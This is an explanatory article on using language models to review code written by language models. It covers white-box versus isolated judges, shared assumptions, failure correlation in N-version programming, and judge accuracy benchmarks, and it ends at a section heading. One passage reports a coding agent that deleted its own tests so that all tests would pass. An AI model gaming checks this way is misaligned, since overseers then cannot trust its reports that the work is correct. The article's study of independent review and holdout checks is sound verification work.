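# Model review of model-written code: when the reviewer is an independent check and when it shares the author's assumptions

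## What does a reviewing model see, and what can it share with the author of the code?

In model review of model-written code, a language model reviews code that a language model also wrote. Ordinarily, a second programmer reads each change before it joins the main codebase. Coding agents, programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that let a model write and run code by itself, now produce changes faster than people can read them. Marcel Mikl of the software consultancy codecentric (2026) relays the case of a financial company that went from 25,000 to 250,000 lines of code a month after adopting such tools and built up a review backlog of a million lines. Teams that can't keep up have started to give the review to a model too.

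The *generator* is the model that writes the code. The *reviewer*, or *judge*, is the model that decides whether the code is right or lists what is wrong with it. Often they are the same model. How useful the review is depends on what material the reviewer gets and what it already has in common with the generator.

### The coding loop

A generator usually writes a program in a *coding loop*, a repeated cycle in which it plans, writes code, runs tests and revises. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's Codex. The software around the model combines standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request into a prompt, the text the model receives. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder or running the tests. If it requests a tool call, the software carries it out,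 appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model sends its final message.

Each new prompt begins with the previous one, so by the time the code is finished, the model's input holds the request, its own earlier messages and reasoning, and the output of every command it chose to run. If this outgrows the context window (the most text a model can process at once), Codex replaces it with a shorter version that preserves the model's understanding of what has happened so far. When a user then types "review your work", the model's input includes its own account of why the work is right.

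The loop also needs a stopping condition. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to Claude Code, the model stops when the work looks done. The guide recommends giving it a check that returns pass or fail, such as a test suite, a build, or a screenshot to compare with a design, so that the model iterates until the check passes. Whoever writes the check decides what counts as done, and a generator often writes its own tests. codecentric's *From Coding Loop to Business Loop* (2026) notes that the loop therefore verifies only what someone has defined within it. If the *specification*, the statement outside the code of what the code must do, leaves out an edge case, the loop will not detect the omission.

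### The judge, its verdict and its two errors

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, a survey of 42 studies of models as judges in software engineering, treat the judge as a function $E$ that turns four inputs into three outputs:

$$(\text{verdict},\ \text{explanation},\ \text{advice}) = E(\text{type},\ \text{criteria},\ \text{item},\ \text{reference})$$

The type of evaluation may be scoring one candidate, comparing two, or ranking several. The criteria are qualities such as correctness or readability, and the item is whatever is being judged. The reference is optional and might be a solution that already works. The explanation and the advice on improving the item are optional outputs. A reviewer of new code usually has no reference, because the new code wouldn't have been needed if a correct solution were already available.

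In practice, the function is a prompt. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* includes one that instructs the model to review a change "made by another engineer" and flag only actionable problems that the change introduced. The model must cite the file and lines for each problem and end with an overall verdict, "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect". The prompt attributes the change to someone else, whichever model wrote it. The survey's formula also has no term for who wrote the item or what else the judge has read.

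A reviewer's verdict can be wrong in two ways. *False acceptance* is approving wrong code, and its rate is the share of wrong programs that the reviewer approves. *False rejection* is rejecting correct code, and its rate is the share of correct programs that the reviewer rejects. Papers differ in what they call a "false positive". Some count an approval as the "positive", so their false positive rate is the rate of false acceptance. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) uses the term for nearly the opposite, a reported defect that matches none of the errors the experimenter planted.

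A reviewer that misses fewer defects tends to raise more false alarms. Anthropic warns that a model told to look for gaps tends to come back with a few even if nothing is wrong with the code, and that a team that chases every one ends up with needless defensive code. OpenAI explains on its alignment blog that it accepted slightly lower recall (the share of real defects that the reviewer finds) in its review agent to reduce false alarms, because people bypass a noisy reviewer. It considers a finding worth reporting only if the expected benefit of a correct one exceeds the effort of having a person check it plus the harm from a false alarm.

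A reviewer's veto rate doesn't measure how often it rejects correct changes or passes wrong ones. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) reports that, across thousands of agent sessions, a model judge vetoes about a quarter, and the agent corrects course in half of those cases. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so some of the vetoes may have hit correct changes, and an unknown number of wrong changes may have passed.

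### White-box and isolated judges

In a post for codecentric, Mikl writes that a judge's value depends on its point of view. He calls a judge with the full context of the coding loop "white box" and says it "shares the same assumptions", while a judge that looks only at the output and a user scenario "can be an independent reviewer". A *user scenario* is a short account of what a user does with the program and what should then happen. A *shared assumption* is a belief about what the code should do that the generator and reviewer both hold, so neither questions it. In these terms, a *white-box judge* has the plan, the conversation, the code and the tests, while an *isolated judge* has the program's behaviour and a scenario.

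This is a practitioner's claim, and the post cites no experiment for it. Mikl supports it with an example and an analogy. In one client project, an agent deleted its own tests because they stood in the way of a refactoring (a restructuring of code that should not change its behaviour), and this served its goal of having all tests pass. Mikl compares this to the holdout set in machine learning, data that developers keep out of a model's training so that the model cannot validate itself. Both are reasons to keep the check out of the generator's control, but they bear less directly on whether a separate judge who reads the conversation will adopt the generator's beliefs. Mikl's wording is also stronger for full context, which *does* mean shared assumptions, than for isolation, which only *can* give independence.

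Mikl uses "white box" to cover both access to the inside and adoption of the author's beliefs. In software testing, the term refers only to access. NIST's *White Box Testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines it as testing that assumes "explicit and substantial knowledge of the internal structure" of the thing under test. A security auditor who reads the source code to find ways to break it is a white-box tester but need not share any of the programmer's beliefs, while a tester who has never seen the code may share all of them. Anyone can verify access by looking at the set-up, but it takes an experiment to establish that the beliefs come with it.

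Access can also help a reviewer. A judge with the session record would easily see the deleted tests in Mikl's story, which a judge who only clicks through the program would miss. codecentric itself recommends reviewing from both inside and outside, because the first finds structural and compliance errors and the second finds errors that appear in use.

Existing tools cover the range. The goal command in Claude Code comes close to a pure white-box judge. According to Anthropic's documentation, after every turn the software sends the stopping condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible" with a short reason. This evaluator runs no commands. Anthropic notes that it judges the condition against what the generator has shown in the conversation, so even when it is a different model from the generator, it has only the generator's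 material to go on.

codecentric's *Don't Let Your AI Cheat* (2026) builds the opposite. A testing agent starts in its own folder with a browser and a file of scenarios, one of which is to enter the correct passcode on a login page and expect to land on the home page. Permission settings bar this agent from the source code. The coding agent, for its part, can neither read nor change the scenarios, which makes them *holdout scenarios*. The two agents have only the running application in common, apart from the fact that both of them are Claude Code.

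Many review setups fall between these extremes. Spotify's judge gets the original prompt and the diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes. The reviewer that Anthropic recommends runs in a fresh context and gets the diff and any criteria the user supplies, but not the reasoning that led to the change. Both reviewers read the code, so they are not isolated, but they do not see the conversation, as a white-box judge in Mikl's sense would.

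### Four things in common

These in-between cases make it useful to specify what a generator and a reviewer share. They could share four things, and an arrangement that removes one may not remove the others.

Of the things a reviewer can share with the author, the conversation is the easiest to remove. Teaching slides from UT Austin contrast asking the builder to look over its change in the same session with asking a model in a new session to read the diff. In the same session, the earlier choices are still in the context, and agreement is "the easy continuation". In Song's notation, a reviewer in a new session draws its findings from $P(\text{findings} \mid \text{artifact})$, where the artifact is the finished code or document, while a reviewer in the old session draws them from $P(\text{findings} \mid \text{artifact}, G)$, where $G$ is the transcript of the generation. Experiments on fresh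 sessions can measure how far the two distributions differ for real models.

The reviewer can also share the author's weights, the numbers that training fixes and that determine how a model responds to any input. A new session of the same model has the same weights, so if training left the model with a false belief about a library, the reviewer will have it too. Another deck from UT Austin distinguishes this problem from the effect of the conversation. When the builder re-checks its work, it is anchored by its earlier diagnosis, and it also still has the blind spots of its model family. A new session addresses only the anchoring. Even switching to another developer's model doesn't guarantee an independent check because, as Song points out, a different model need not have different training data or make different errors.

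A request is a few sentences long, but a program involves thousands of details, so the generator has to infer much of what is required. A reviewer who starts from the same sentences may fill the gaps in the same way, even if the two have no contact. The request can also be out of date. codecentric describes an insurance company whose AI-supported calculation logic was technically clean, but three months before launch the company discovered that a regulatory change had long since altered the underlying rule. A reviewer who checked the code against the old rule would have been right to find it correct, and a user scenario based on that rule would also have passed.

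Finally, a reviewer can share the author's evidence. In an example from the UT Austin slides, a user reports that cached data leaks between customers. The agent edits the cache code, adds a test, runs the suite, sees everything pass and declares the fix correct. A reviewer who takes the passing run as proof relies on the agent's choice of what to test, even if the reviewer is another model in a separate session that never saw the conversation.

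An isolated reviewer doesn't see the conversation in which the code was written. It also avoids sharing the generator's evidence if it runs the program itself, but not if it relies on screenshots the generator chose. If it is the same model as the generator, it still has the same weights. The table shows what the generator and reviewer share under five arrangements. In the fourth, the reviewer is a different model that starts without the generation conversation, as is usual.

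| Arrangement | Conversation | Weights and training | Reading of the requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fresh session of the same model, code and request | No | Yes | Same words, and the same model may fill the gaps in the same way | Only if the generator's tests come with the code |
| Fresh session of the same model, code only | No | Yes | No request to read; the reviewer infers the purpose from the code | Only if the generator's tests come with the code |
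| Another model, code and request | No | Not the weights; training data may overlap | Same words, but a second model interprets them | Only if the generator's tests come with the code |
| Running program plus user scenario | No | Yes, if the same model judges | Only if the scenario rests on the generator's reading | No, if the judge operates the program itself |

A comparison can easily change two columns at once unintentionally. Song's experiment has conditions that match the first four rows. The paper cautions that comparing self-review in the old session with review of the bare artifact in a new one changes both the conversation and the visibility of the request, so either could explain a difference in the results. The first version of the paper mislabelled two of its conditions on these points.

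### A weekly call in Berlin

A constructed example shows how the columns can differ. A user in Berlin asks for a calendar program that repeats a call at 9:00 every Monday, starting on 2 March 2026. The generator assumes that a week is 168 hours. Its plan is to store the first start time and add 168 hours for each repeat, and its code does so. Its test, which passes, creates ten calls and checks that consecutive calls start exactly 168 hours apart.

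Germany puts its clocks forward by an hour on Sunday 29 March 2026. The call on Monday 23 March starts at 9:00 in Berlin, which is 8:00 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). UTC has no summer time, so adding 168 hours puts the next call at 8:00 UTC on 30 March, which is 10:00 in Berlin. Every later call is also an hour late until the clocks go back on 25 October.

The ten calls in the test run into May, well past the change, but the test still passes because it checks only the interval, not the hour. Any number of additional tests of this kind would pass too.

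A white-box judge now reads the session. The plan specifies 168 hours, the code adds 168 hours, and the test confirms 168 hours, so the judge approves the code, which is a false acceptance. All three items come from one belief, so their agreement is not independent support for it. A judge that happened to think of clock changes could have stopped at the line that adds 168 hours and caught the error weeks before any user did. But nothing in the session would have reminded it of them, and the passing test made it easy to move on.

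An isolated judge gets the program and a scenario: set up a weekly call for 9:00 on Mondays, open the April calendar, and expect the call at 9:00 each week. The judge opens April and finds the call at 10:00. It can catch this error by comparing two times of day, without knowing anything about time zones. The judge could be the same model as the generator, and the shared weights would do no harm here because the expected hour comes from the scenario rather than the model.

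The isolated judge can catch the fault only if the scenario triggers it. A scenario that runs from 2 March to 23 March covers four calls, all at 9:00, so the judge approves the same wrong program. The program also passes a scenario that covers only November. And if the generator drafts the scenario and writes that each call should come 168 hours after the last, the scenario gives the judge the mistaken assumption, even though the judge was shown none of the conversation or code.

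## How much does a second check add when both checkers fail on the same problems?

In the Berlin example, an isolated judge whose scenario repeats the generator's mistake adds nothing. Most reviewers add something but are not fully independent. How much they add depends on how often they fail on the same tasks as the generator, and probability theory gives the exact relationship.

### The escape rate

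For a task $x$, let $g(x)$ be the chance that the generator writes wrong code, and $m(x)$ the chance that the reviewer accepts this wrong code when it sees it. The chance that both happen is $g(x)\,m(x)$. The average over all tasks is the *escape rate*, the share of tasks on which wrong code gets through:

$$E[g\,m] = E[g]\,E[m] + \mathrm{Cov}(g, m)$$

Here $E$ is the average over tasks, and the covariance, Cov, is the average of $(g - E[g])(m - E[m])$. It is positive if the reviewer tends to be weak on the tasks where the generator is weak, and zero if there is no such tendency. Anyone who multiplies the two average error rates assumes that the covariance is zero.

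Suppose that half of a team's tasks are easy and half are hard, with these chances:

| Tasks | Generator errs | Reviewer accepts the wrong code | Wrong code gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Hard half | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.266 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.134 |

Multiplying the generator's average error rate (20%) by the reviewer's average miss rate (40%) gives an escape rate of 8%. The actual rate is 13.4%, because nearly all the wrong code comes from the hard tasks, where the reviewer's miss rate is highest. The difference of 5.4 percentage points is the covariance between the two rates across tasks. In 100 tasks the generator writes 20 wrong programs, and the reviewer stops between six and seven of them, while a team that assumed independence would expect it to stop 12.

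A reviewer's measured miss rate also depends on which errors an experimenter uses to test it. If every task contained one planted error, as hard to spot as the generator's own, this reviewer would miss 40% of them. It misses 67% of the wrong programs the generator actually writes (13.4 out of 20). This 67% is the false acceptance rate the team experiences, and it already includes the effect of the covariance.

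Running the same reviewer again helps less than the average rates suggest. If it reviews every program twice, with an independent chance $m(x)$ of missing the error each time, 9.3% of tasks still end in approved wrong code, while multiplying the averages gives 3.2%. The result is higher because the errors that survive the first pass are mostly of the kind the reviewer is bad at finding.

The covariance can also be negative. A reviewer that missed 70% of the errors on the easy tasks and 10% on the hard ones would have the same average as before, but the escape rate would fall to 2.6%.

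### From pairs of programs to pairs of checks

The escape-rate formula adapts a result about pairs of programs. In N-version programming, a technique from the late 1970s, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. If the versions failed independently, two that each fail once in a thousand runs would fail together once in a million. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, used a model to explain why that estimate is too optimistic, even if the teams never talk to each other.

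Their model imagines all the programs that teams might write for a specification. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a program picked at random from this collection fails on the input $x$. Eckhardt and Lee call this function the intensity of coincident errors, and later authors call it difficulty. Two programs picked separately both fail on a random input with probability

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

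In this model, the two programs fail independently on any one input. But when the input is unknown, one program's failure is a sign that the input is difficult, which makes the other program more likely to fail too. The variance in difficulty is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a toy example with five inputs, one of which arrives 99% of the time and never causes a failure. A single random program fails on 0.58% of occasions, and two random programs fail together on 0.37%. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on only about 0.003%. The second program still prevents over a third of the failures, but anyone who assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of about 110.

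Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two programs come from different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

This is the escape-rate formula with two programs in place of a generator and a reviewer. Two programs developed with the same method can never have a lower probability of failing together than they would if their failures were independent. Using a different method for each program can lower that probability further, provided that the inputs that are difficult for one method are easy for the other.

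*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) is the closest precedent for code review. It models two ways of looking for faults in the same program, and the number of faults both miss depends on the same covariance. It follows that if two passes of technique A would leave a program as unreliable as two passes of technique B, one pass of each would leave it at least as reliable, and more reliable unless each fault is as hard to find with A as with B.

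Data from computer science students illustrate the model. Of these students, 27 checked code by reading it and 36 by running functional tests. Both groups worked on two simulated railway signalling programs with eight planted faults each. In one program, the readers missed 44.0% of the faults on average and the testers 49.3%. If their misses were independent, a reader and a tester would both miss 21.7% of the faults, but the fault-by-fault results give only 17.9%. One fault, for example, was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers. Two readers would both have missed 25.3%. In the other program, the covariance was slightly positive, and the fault-by-fault figure for a reader and a tester was 19.9%, compared with 19.4% under independence.

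The figures for pairs are calculated from individual results, and in a program with eight faults, one or two faults can change the sign of the covariance. Still, the figures make it plausible that two checks of different kinds can together miss fewer faults than they would if their misses were independent.

### Hard tasks and shared beliefs

A positive covariance shows that two parties tend to fail in the same places, but not why. Sometimes the task is hard. A generator that writes a scheduler for hundreds of simultaneous jobs may overlook one order of events that causes a failure, and a reviewer may miss it too because there are too many orders to check. This can happen without either relying on a false assumption. A stronger reviewer, more time or a few thousand random tests would probably help.

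The calendar program from Berlin is easy by comparison, and the problem there is that a reviewer may share the author's assumption that a week is 168 hours. Given more time, such a reviewer would probably just check the same rule more thoroughly. It needs an outside fact, such as the expected hour.

A reviewer can let through much more wrong code when the errors come from an assumption it shares with the generator than when they are careless slips, even if the generator errs equally often. Suppose the generator gets a task wrong in one attempt out of five, and the reviewer accepts 10% of programs with careless slips but 90% of wrong programs that rest on a shared assumption. Wrong code then gets through in 2% of attempts if all the errors are slips, and in 18% if they all come from the shared assumption.

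To tell whether people failed together because the task was hard or because they shared a false belief, an experimenter has to look at their wrong answers. People who fail on a hard task for their own reasons will often give different wrong answers, so comparing the answers at least reveals that something is wrong. People with the same false belief tend to give the same wrong answer. If versions fail together more often than independence predicts, their failures are correlated, but the programmers didn't necessarily share a belief. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a misconception common among programmers is just one reason an input can have a high $\theta$, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it.

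### Twenty-seven programs by students

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification for an anti-missile system. The program takes up to 100 radar points and a set of parameters, evaluates 15 conditions, many geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other.

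A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. All 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the corresponding value in the output of a heavily tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, only about 127 such coincidences would have been expected from their individual failure rates. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations higher. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities.

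Knight and Leveson also examined the faults, which gives more direct evidence about shared beliefs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give different results when numerical precision is limited. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification, which had gone through a round of debugging in an earlier experiment.

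Programs with the same mistake didn't always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault made the affected programs fail on between 71 and 206 inputs each, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail. Of two programs missing the 180-degree case, one failed on 231 inputs and the other on 37, all of which were among the 231. The amount of overlap depended on the rest of each program's algorithm.

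About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. One hypothesis from Knight and Leveson is that compilers and tests catch individual slips but leave common misconceptions behind. A coding loop also compiles and tests the code before a reviewer sees it. If the hypothesis is right, the remaining errors may be the ones the reviewer is most likely to share, although the experiment was not designed to test this.

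### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), which ran 23 models between them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each combination of agent and model was asked to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

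Of these 48 versions, 27 never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115.36 that independence predicts. This ratio is smaller than the tenfold excess among the students, but one very poor version raised the expected count. It failed on 10,469 inputs, and chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Among the 13 Pascal versions, Ron and colleagues counted 419 coincidences, where independence predicts 2.70.

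Changing the agent made surprisingly little difference to whether two versions failed on the same inputs. Among pairs in which both versions failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs from different agents and 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent. Exact matches were also common between versions in different languages, occurring in 81 of 146 such pairs.

#### The wrong circle

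Most of these coincidences come from a mistake about circles. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many versions used the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

If a triangle has no angle above 90 degrees, the smallest circle that contains its corners is also the circle that passes through all three. If the triangle is long and flat, the two circles can be very different. For example, a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. A program that mistakenly uses the second circle will answer that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6, although they do.

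This mistake looks much more like the result of a shared assumption than of a hard problem. The correct calculation needs only an extra check for flat triangles, and more than half of the versions had no failures on the million inputs, including all 11 Codex versions that passed the acceptance tests. The mistake is also hard to find by chance, since every faulty version had passed 200 random tests.

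#### The ambiguous angle

Ron and colleagues found that the specification was ambiguous about two other conditions, which concern the angle at a point. A program can measure the interior angle, which is at most $\pi$ (180 degrees), and compare it with $\pi - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance, or it can measure the angle on the other side and compare that with $\pi + \epsilon$. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic, but the specification requires a comparison function that treats nearly equal numbers as equal, and with this function they can give different answers in borderline cases. The reference program used the interior angle and the failing versions from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used the other one, so the disagreements counted as failures.

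A reviewer that read the specification as Gemini did would have approved this code, and it isn't obvious that the mistake would be the reviewer's. Knight and Leveson used the same specification and thought that none of the common faults in their experiment came from it. Their cosine fault was similar, involving two rules that agree in exact arithmetic but can give different results under limited precision, and they attributed it to the programmers. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the angle rule better than the circle rule, because a circle that only has to contain three points plainly need not pass through them.

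#### What voting removes

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and had each group vote. A group fails on an input when at least two of its members do. The mean number of failures in a million inputs fell from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions.

Judging by the reported counts, the correlation mattered despite the two-thirds reduction. The worst version alone produced over half of all failures, but the other two members of a group could usually outvote it because most of its failures didn't coincide with another version's. The shared mistake was much harder to outvote. Eighteen versions had between 100 and 1,000 failures each, and 5,406 of the groups contain at least two of them. If all 18 failed on the same 419 inputs, those groups alone would produce a mean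 of 130.96 failures across all groups, almost exactly the mean that the paper reports.

On the same assumption, a single version failed on 157 of the 419 inputs on average. Voting reduced this only to 131, although it removed practically all the failures that versions did not share. When more than a third of the candidates make the same mistake, as 18 of the 48 did here, a majority of three is not much safer than a single version. The worst groups of three still failed on all 419 inputs.

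The student programs also gained from voting. According to Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review, the average group of three was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Twelve models on contest problems

Both of these experiments used a single specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages from three styles of prompt, with five samples for each combination. The study excluded solutions that failed any of three basic tests.

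If two solutions fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ out of $T$ tests, they would share $F_iF_j/T$ failures on average by chance. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs of solutions exceeded this number by a statistically significant margin. On edge cases, such as the largest input the problem permits, 71.8% did. This baseline treats every test as equally likely to catch a given solution, so it can't fully separate hard tests from common misconceptions. Analyzing edge cases separately reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

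Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much of the possible benefit a vote achieves. A group's reliability is 1 on a problem if the majority passes every test, and 0 otherwise. The gain from voting is the group's reliability minus the average reliability of its members. They divided this gain by the gain the same group would have had if its members failed independently. A value of 1 means that correlation did not reduce the gain, and a value of 0 means that the group was no more reliable than its average member.

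| Members of the group | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| At least two prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Voting therefore achieved less than half of the improvement that independence would have given, and about a quarter when all the versions came from one model. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single solutions to 0.91 for groups of five. Varying the model helped much more than varying the language, and varying the prompt style hardly helped. Telling a reviewer to think differently may therefore do little to make it independent, though these prompts were for writing code, not reviewing it.

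Results vary widely between pairs of models, which the averages don't show. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures, and groups of five drawn from them achieved 0.69 of the possible gain. But adding a weaker model may not improve the result, even if it fails on different problems. The most reliable mixed pair, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS by itself reached 0.98.

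The evidence for shared mistakes comes from a manual inspection of about 650 partly correct programs for 15 of the problems. In one problem, a program had to use the arrangement of values on a grid to work out how they were connected. The 34 partly correct solutions showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most made the same underlying mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the dimensions of the grid, and ignoring the arrangement. The test failures alone would have made these programs look quite diverse.

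In another problem, many solutions worked through $K$ steps one at a time instead of using a direct formula, and all of them timed out on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 solutions that timed out this way, and the strongest models wrote none, so changing the model would clearly have helped here.

How far the results apply to current systems is uncertain. The sample includes none of the top models of 2026, and Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the largest systems because of cost. The stronger models in the sample had less in common with the others, which is encouraging for pairs of different models. But solutions from the same strong model still tended to fail together, especially on edge cases.

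The paper also argues that contest problems are a best case for independence, because they are short and precisely specified, with one correct behaviour. Real projects are more ambiguous, which gives models more chances to make the same guess. That seems right, but contest problems also often contain deliberate traps for people who take the obvious approach, and everyday code may contain fewer of them.

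### Writing a bug and recognising it

All of these experiments with complete programs compare authors, so they estimate how $g$ for one author varies with $g$ for another. The escape rate, however, depends on $m$, the chance that a reviewer accepts wrong code. The two could differ a good deal. A model that would itself have computed the circumcircle may notice the error in someone else's code, because it can more easily try a flat triangle when it has only one function to check. A model that would have written the correct version might also approve the wrong one if the code looks professional and the tests pass.

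The student readers and testers did look for faults in existing code, but they were people, and the faults were planted. No other agent reviewed any of the 48 programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment. To estimate the covariance for models, an experimenter has to show reviewers the wrong programs that particular generators actually wrote and record which ones the reviewers accept. Measures of how similar two models' errors are, or of how much a verifier adds to a generator, can then help explain the result.

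## How often are model reviewers right about code?

A reviewer that decided by coin toss would be completely independent of the generator. It would reject half of the wrong programs, on easy and hard tasks alike, but also half of the correct ones. Independence is therefore of little use unless the reviewer can tell correct code from wrong code.

### Ways to measure accuracy

The most direct test is to show a reviewer one program and ask whether it is correct. Repeating this over a set of correct and wrong programs gives the rates of false acceptance and false rejection. A team needs both rates, because a reviewer can lower either one just by becoming stricter or more lenient.

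An experimenter can also show the reviewer two programs for the same task, one correct and one wrong, and ask which is correct. Guessing scores 50%, and the reviewer's strictness doesn't affect the score because it has to pick exactly one. This makes reviewers easy to compare, but in ordinary review, a developer who submits a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase) usually gives the reviewer only one version.

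In other experiments, the reviewer lists the defects it finds, and researchers compare its list with the known defects. This gives recall and *precision*, the share of reported defects that are real. Both figures depend on how complete the known list is. A real defect missing from the known list counts as a false alarm if the reviewer reports it and isn't counted as a miss if the reviewer overlooks it.

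### Choosing between two programs

In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 26 model judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to coding contest problems. They collected several answers to each problem from models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then paired one that passed every test with one that failed. The judges had to pick the correct answer without running any code.

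In the code generation task, the judges chose between two programs. In the repair task, they also saw a faulty program with its error message and chose between two attempts to fix it. In the unit test task, they chose which of two tests, each with an input and an expected output, had the right output. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its score is the average of the two. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for eight of the judges.

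| Judge | Type | Code generation | Repair | Unit tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-14B | Trained as a judge | 59.1 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 57.0 |
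| Self-Taught-70B | Trained as a judge | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | General | 53.2 | 57.9 | 53.3 | 54.8 |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did much better than the rest. Each of the 17 averaged between 62.6% and 82.1%, while the other nine models averaged between 52.9% and 59.1%, not far above guessing. Training a model specifically as a judge helped little. Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose reasoning model, beat a specialised judge almost nine times its size.

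A judge would score 82% if it recognised the correct program in only 64% of pairs and guessed in the rest, since half of its guesses would be right on average.

Swapping the order of the programs also changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to pick whichever program came second, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. A reviewer of a single program can't make this mistake, but the result shows that verdicts can depend on factors unrelated to the code.

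Jiang and colleagues also had ten open models score each program separately from one to five, which is closer to ordinary review. About half of the pairs ended in ties. QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, the wrong one higher in 7%, and both the same in 47%. Many of these judges could evidently distinguish the two programs when comparing them side by side but not when scoring them separately.

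#### Stronger authors are harder to review

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. Across 12 judges, accuracy averaged 79% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a harder version of the task, a judge had to prefer a correct program to every wrong one among five attempts at the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 82% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the programs and in 42% when it wrote them itself. Leniency towards its own code can't fully explain the drop, because Claude Sonnet 4's rate also fell, from 73% to 44%, on the same two sets of programs.

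Jiang and colleagues suspect that coding style and formatting influence the judges. Another possible reason is that a strong generator solves the easier problems on every attempt, and the benchmark drops problems that have no wrong answers. The generator's remaining mistakes are therefore probably subtle. A team that upgrades its generator may then see fewer errors, but its reviewer may catch a smaller share of them.

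The author's explanation of the code helped judges slightly. On average, they were right 71.4% of the time when they saw the author's whole answer, including any explanation, 70.3% when they saw only the code, and 69.3% when they saw the code without comments. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better without the explanation. This is weak evidence that a reviewer can benefit from reading the author's explanation, because both programs in a pair come from the same model, and a confident tone in one explanation may cancel out the same tone in the other.

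### Comments, names and unused functions

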